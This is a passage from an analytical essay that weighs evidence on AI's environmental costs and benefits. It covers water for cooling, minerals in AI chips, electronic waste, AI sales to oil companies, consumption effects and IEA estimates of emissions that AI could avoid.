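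Market-based figures can be meaningful. At its data centre in Iowa, Google subtracted only clean power it had bought on the same local grid for the same hour, which lowered its emissions figure from 0.478 to 0.080 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Such contracts can help to pay for new wind farms. Certificates for power generated at another time and place are much weaker evidence, which is why Luccioni and colleagues want location-based reporting to be mandatory. Brevini's statement that more computing means more emissions holds for most grids, but hardly at all in Iceland or Norway, where nearly all electricity comes from low-carbon sources.

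### Water

Brevini's claim about water covers only cooling. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which doesn't return to the local supply. Power stations also evaporate water when generating the centres' electricity, often far from the centres themselves. In the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity used about 800 billion litres more. The second figure includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which also serve other purposes.

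This is why Ren objected to Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt. At the Berkeley researchers' average rate for US electricity, power generation would add about 1.1 millilitres, making the total roughly five times Google's figure but still only about a quarter of a teaspoon.

In her 2026 article, Brevini adds company figures, but only for 2022. That year, Google's data centres used 20 per cent more water than in 2021, and Microsoft's water consumption rose by 34 per cent to nearly 1.7 billion gallons (6.4 billion litres). Google's consumption has kept rising and reached about 8.1 billion gallons (31 billion litres) in 2024. These totals include search, email and video as well as AI.

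Data centres don't have to evaporate water, and Microsoft says its newer design uses none for cooling. Saravanos and Stott cite a Microsoft-led life-cycle assessment in *Nature*, which found that cooling chips with cold plates or immersing them in liquid could reduce water use by 31 to 52 per cent and energy demand by 15 to 20 per cent. Other ways of saving water on site, such as air cooling in a hot climate, can use more electricity and so move some of the water use to the power station.

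National and global totals are a poor measure of the harm from water use. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but using a litre of water does much more harm in a dry valley than beside a large lake. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021. That is only about 2 per cent of the Berkeley researchers' estimate of on-site use at all US data centres in 2023, but it was more than a quarter of the city's water. Residents learned the figure only after a newspaper requested it and the city went to court to keep it secret. Annual averages can also hide the worst periods, because servers cooled by evaporation need the most water in hot weather, when rivers and reservoirs are often low.

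## Evidence on minerals, electronic waste, oil extraction and consumption

Brevini's case also covers mining, electronic waste, oil extraction and consumption, where the evidence is thinner than for electricity. Researchers have taken AI chips apart and measured the metals in them, but the e-waste figures come from a model. The evidence about oil comes mostly from contracts and former insiders, and the argument about consumption is based on a forecast.

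### Minerals

For *More than Carbon* (2025), Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues dismantled an Nvidia A100, the most widely used chip for training AI from 2020 until late 2023. They ground up the parts, measured the elements in them and used the results in a life-cycle assessment that covers 16 kinds of environmental harm. Electricity use accounted for about 97 per cent of the climate effect of training OpenAI's GPT-4. Manufacturing, which here includes mining, accounted for 71 per cent of the depletion of minerals and metals and more than 94 per cent of the toxic effects linked to cancer. Clean electricity would therefore remove most of the carbon emissions from training but little of the harm from metals. This supports Brevini's view that a data centre running on wind power still has a footprint.

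The heatsink, the block that draws heat away from the chip, is 98 per cent copper and accounts for 80 per cent of the mineral depletion from making the card. Copper mining can cause acid drainage and contaminate soil and water with heavy metals, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks.

Training a single model uses modest amounts of material. In *From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025), Falk, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 takes the equivalent of the full working lives of 1,174 to 8,800 A100 chips, which means mining and eventually discarding up to 7 tonnes of toxic elements. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows how efficiently developers use their chips or how soon they replace them. Using chips for three years instead of one would cut the number needed by about two thirds. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size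 either, so both studies rely on outside estimates of it.

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) models 174 Nvidia cards released between 2013 and 2024, and estimates that the emissions from making one card rose from about 50 to about 200 kilograms of CO2e. The figures for recent cards are uncertain. The model gives 225 kilograms for Nvidia's H100, whereas Nvidia's own figure works out at 164, and most of the difference comes from the memory chips.

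Their estimates of metal depletion per card hardly changed, but this follows from the method. Nearly all of the depletion comes from parts such as the heatsink and the circuit board, and the model assigns every card the same amount for these because data were lacking. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026 by the French environment agency ADEME, reports a similar weakness. When its researchers replaced generic data with measurements from a dismantled A100, the carbon estimate changed by less than 2 per cent, but the estimates for minerals and metals changed by up to 33 per cent. Studies that use generic data are therefore much more reliable on carbon than on mining.

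Sales of AI cards have grown faster than the footprint of each card. Nvidia sold about 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the cards Nvidia sold in the year to the third quarter of 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes of CO2e. That is roughly 0.4 per cent of the 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that the IEA attributes to data centres' electricity.

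Manufacturing will account for a larger share of AI hardware's emissions as electricity gets cleaner. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an assessment by Google staff of five of the company's own AI chips over an assumed life of six years. Making the chips, the servers around them and the buildings accounted for 9 to 11 per cent of lifetime emissions at the local grids' average emissions rate, and 20 to 26 per cent after Google subtracted its purchases of clean power. The study covers only greenhouse gases, not the metals used to make the chips.

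Petersen's objection about counting the whole IT industry doesn't apply to dedicated AI chips, because companies would not have bought them without AI, but it does apply to estimates of total mineral demand. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, cites IEA projections that data centres of all kinds will need more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year by 2030, which could be up to 2 per cent of world demand for each. An ordinary server contains about a kilogram of copper, according to *Expert Assessment*, so half a million tonnes would be enough for some 500 million servers, far more than companies buy in a year. Most of the copper must therefore go into cables, transformers and other equipment in and around the buildings.

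Data centres will take a larger share of gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that their demand in 2030 could equal up to 10 per cent of today's supply, and that China does 95 per cent of the refining. The risk is mainly to supply. Producers recover most gallium as a by-product of aluminium and zinc production, so higher demand for gallium does not necessarily mean new mines.

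Lithium is a weak example of AI's effect on mining. The European Commission's forecast of a 3,500 per cent rise in EU demand by 2050 is mainly about batteries, as Brevini notes when she cites it. The IEA expects worldwide lithium demand to more than triple by 2040, mainly because of electric vehicles, battery storage and other energy technologies. Many of those batteries help to replace fossil fuels.

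Data centres use some lithium in their backup and storage batteries. The IEA expects them to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, Eco-Business reports in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. If those batteries could run for four hours at full power, they would hold at most 100 gigawatt-hours. Global battery demand in 2025 alone was more than 1,500 gigawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. The damage to South American wetlands that Brevini describes may be severe, but AI is responsible for only a small part of it. Copper would be a better example of AI's demand for minerals.

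### Electronic waste

Brevini's figure of 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022 comes from the Global E-waste Monitor 2024, which projects 82 million tonnes in 2030. These totals include everything with a plug or battery, such as fridges and phones.

The main source on AI's contribution to e-waste is *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, a modelling study by Wang and colleagues in *Nature Computational Science* (2024). They estimated that generative AI would produce between 1.2 and 5.0 million tonnes of e-waste in total from 2020 to 2030, depending on how quickly its use grows. The estimate covers processors, storage and power supplies, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*. Shaolei Ren, who was not one of the researchers, told the centre that the study used the best public data and a valid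 method.

Generative AI's share of the total is small in every scenario. If all e-waste grows steadily between the monitor's two figures, the world will discard roughly 760 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030, and generative AI would account for about 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of it. But its yearly share could rise steeply, from about 0.004 per cent in 2023 to about 3 per cent in 2030. IET's *Generative AI technology is creating a growing e-waste problem, study warns* reports that the study put the waste at 2,600 tonnes in 2023, and the co-author Asaf Tzachor told Frontline that it could reach 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030 if companies do nothing to reduce it.

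The estimate of 2.5 million tonnes of waste in 2030 looks too high when compared with sales. Nvidia sold a little over a million AI cards in each quarter of 2025. Spreading 2.5 million tonnes over that year's cards gives roughly half a tonne per card, many times the combined weight of a card and its share of a server. Other companies make AI chips too, but servers usually run for several years, so companies would need to buy many times more hardware within a year or two of 2025 to produce that much waste in 2030.

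Two of the study's assumptions could change its result considerably. Reusing servers and their parts, and recycling the materials, would cut the waste by 16 to 86 per cent. Tzachor said in Physics World's *Generative AI has an electronic waste problem, researchers warn* that restrictions on chip exports could increase the waste, as could companies replacing servers early to save on running costs. Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Google assumes six years for its machines, while *From FLOPs to Footprints* cites a study of 18,688 Nvidia processors in which the average time to a failure that needed intervention was about 2.8 years.

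Brevini's claim is also about where the waste goes, which tonnage figures don't show. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues left illegal and informal disposal out of their assessment of the A100 because the standard databases don't cover it, and they warn that the true harm from disposal is probably higher than they estimated. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, cites health studies from places that receive e-waste. One found raised levels of lead and other metals in the blood of teenage scavengers at a large dump in Lagos, and damaged DNA in their cheek cells. These studies show how harmful e-waste can be to the people who handle it, but not whether any of it came from AI servers. The large companies that own those servers could track their old equipment more easily than households can.

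### AI in the oil and gas industry

There is good evidence that technology companies sell AI to oil companies. Karen Hao reported in *The Atlantic* in 2024 that Microsoft had sold AI to ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell to speed up exploration and extraction, according to a summary by the AI Now Institute. By the institute's account, Microsoft's deals were worth hundreds of millions of dollars and led to tens of millions of tonnes of emissions, several times what the company was removing from the air. The institute adds that no large technology company fully discloses its business with the fossil fuel industry.

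Some of the criticism comes from former employees. Holly Alpine was a senior manager at Microsoft until 2024, when she and her husband Will, also a manager there, resigned and started a campaign. Changemakr's *Dangerous consequences*, an article about her, argues that AI's greater danger to the climate is that it helps companies extract oil and gas faster and more cheaply. It also accuses the IEA of helping AI's supporters by comparing data centres' emissions with the savings from green uses while leaving out oil. A former manager is a good witness to what a company sold and what its staff knew about it, but is less able to show how much oil would otherwise have stayed in the ground.

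Sales forecasts are even weaker evidence. Brevini cites a Zion Market Research forecast that the market for AI in oil and gas would be worth about US$4.01 billion in 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, the research firm Gartner later forecast that the industry would spend US$1.5 billion on AI software in 2024 and US$2.9 billion in 2027. Zion may also have counted hardware and services, but its forecast still looks high. Sales totals also combine software that finds oil with software that finds methane leaks, a use the IEA lists among AI's benefits for the climate.

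Showing that AI raises extraction would require comparing the output of similar fields with and without the software, at the same oil prices. Even a clear rise at those fields would overstate the effect on the climate, because more oil from one company lowers the world price a little, and some of its competitors then pump less. Any estimate of the emissions AI causes in this way, including Hao's tens of millions of tonnes, therefore depends on assumptions about how much extra oil the software yields and how much competitors cut back. Brevini's reasoning is sound in that companies pay for this software because they expect it to make extraction more profitable, and more profitable fields tend to produce more, but the size of the increase is unknown.

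### Consumption

Brevini's argument about uber-consumerism needs evidence that AI raises total purchases. Apart from a consultancy forecast, she offers little, as Petersen noted.

An online shop can easily test whether its recommendations work by showing them to only half of its customers and comparing what the two groups spend. If the group that sees them spends more, the recommendations work, but the extra money may have come from rival shops, as Petersen suggested. A better test would track both groups' spending across all sellers, for instance through bank records. Researchers would also need to know what people bought, because an extra streaming subscription does far less environmental harm than an extra flight.

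Household budgets limit how much advertising alone can raise consumption. People can save less or borrow more for a while, but a lasting rise usually requires higher incomes or lower prices. Brevini's point about cheaper production is therefore more promising than the one about advertising. If AI makes companies more productive, people as a group can afford more, and many of the things they buy will take energy to make.

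The IEA modelled a version of this in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). In its model, economic growth driven by AI would raise energy demand, but by proportionally less than output. The agency concludes that energy policy and energy technology matter more for future demand. The model covers growth in general, so it does not measure the effect of advertising, and its result depends on assumptions about efficiency and which industries grow. It gives some support to the idea that AI increases energy use outside data centres, but suggests that the increase is proportionally smaller than the growth itself.

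Consumption of computing has risen. Morand and colleagues point out that AI cards add to the industry's other equipment rather than replacing it. They also found that Nvidia's cards became far more efficient between 2013 and 2025 but drew slightly more power each, because designers used the gains to make them do more calculations. This is a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use and cancels some or all of the saving. It is a reason to take Brevini's worry seriously, but buying more computing is different from buying more consumer goods, such as shoes.

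### Emissions that AI could avoid

The best-known estimate of AI's climate benefits comes from the IEA's *AI and climate change*, where the agency calculates that existing AI applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions that year, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), and about four times what the IEA expects data centres to emit. If data centres' electricity use grows faster than expected, the avoided emissions would still be three times what they emit.

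The total combines many small improvements. Better control of heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10 per cent, better routes and driving can cut a vehicle's by 5 to 10 per cent, and a better fuel mix can raise the efficiency of cement production by more than 2 per cent. The IEA left out any breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as better batteries, so the estimate is cautious in that respect.

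The estimated saving of 1,400 million tonnes is optimistic because it assumes that companies and households will adopt AI tools widely, and the IEA sees "currently no momentum" towards this. It warns that the effect in 2035 could be marginal without better data, skills and regulation. Increased consumption could also cancel the savings, for example if self-driving cars draw people away from trains and buses. By the IEA's figures, the world would need to achieve about a quarter of the potential saving to offset the emissions of data centres, or a third if they grow faster.

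The IEA's 2026 update is similar. Eco-Business reports an estimate that existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies deploy them at scale. That saving is nearly four times the electricity that the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. But energy companies told the agency in a survey that they lacked digital skills, had fragmented data and worried about cyberattacks.

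In its press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA adds that energy-intensive companies could cut their energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points with proven AI applications. The fact that these applications already work counts against Brevini's view that AI mostly helps people manage the effects of climate change. However, emissions don't necessarily fall as much as energy costs. If a steelmaker with lower energy bills cuts its prices and sells more steel, its total emissions fall by less than its emissions per tonne.

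AI's environmental harms and benefits also come largely from different kinds of software. Much of the new demand for electricity comes from generating video, reasoning at length and running AI agents. The savings come mainly from tools that control machinery, forecast demand and detect faults, which a cement plant can use without a larger chatbot. The potential savings are therefore a good reason to use those tools more widely, but they do little to justify every new data centre.

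### AI and the carbon-intensive economy

Brevini argues more broadly that AI strengthens an economy built on fossil fuels. The strongest evidence for this is what the AI industry buys: electricity, copper and, increasingly, equipment for burning gas. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70 per cent in 2025, according to Eco-Business, and a gas plant can run for decades. AI's effects on oil extraction and shopping could be larger, but nobody can yet estimate either reliably.

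Investment patterns also fit her account of how companies choose what to build. The largest technology companies spent more than US$400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected their spending to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, while energy companies are slow to adopt climate tools that already work. This supports her argument that a profit-seeking industry will not solve the climate crisis unprompted. It is weaker evidence that AI makes the rest of the economy dirtier, because unused climate tools do not change emissions.

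If the IEA is right that energy policy matters more than growth from AI, AI's effect on emissions will vary widely from place to place. A factory that uses AI to double its output will add much more carbon if its electricity comes from coal than if it comes from wind, water or nuclear power.
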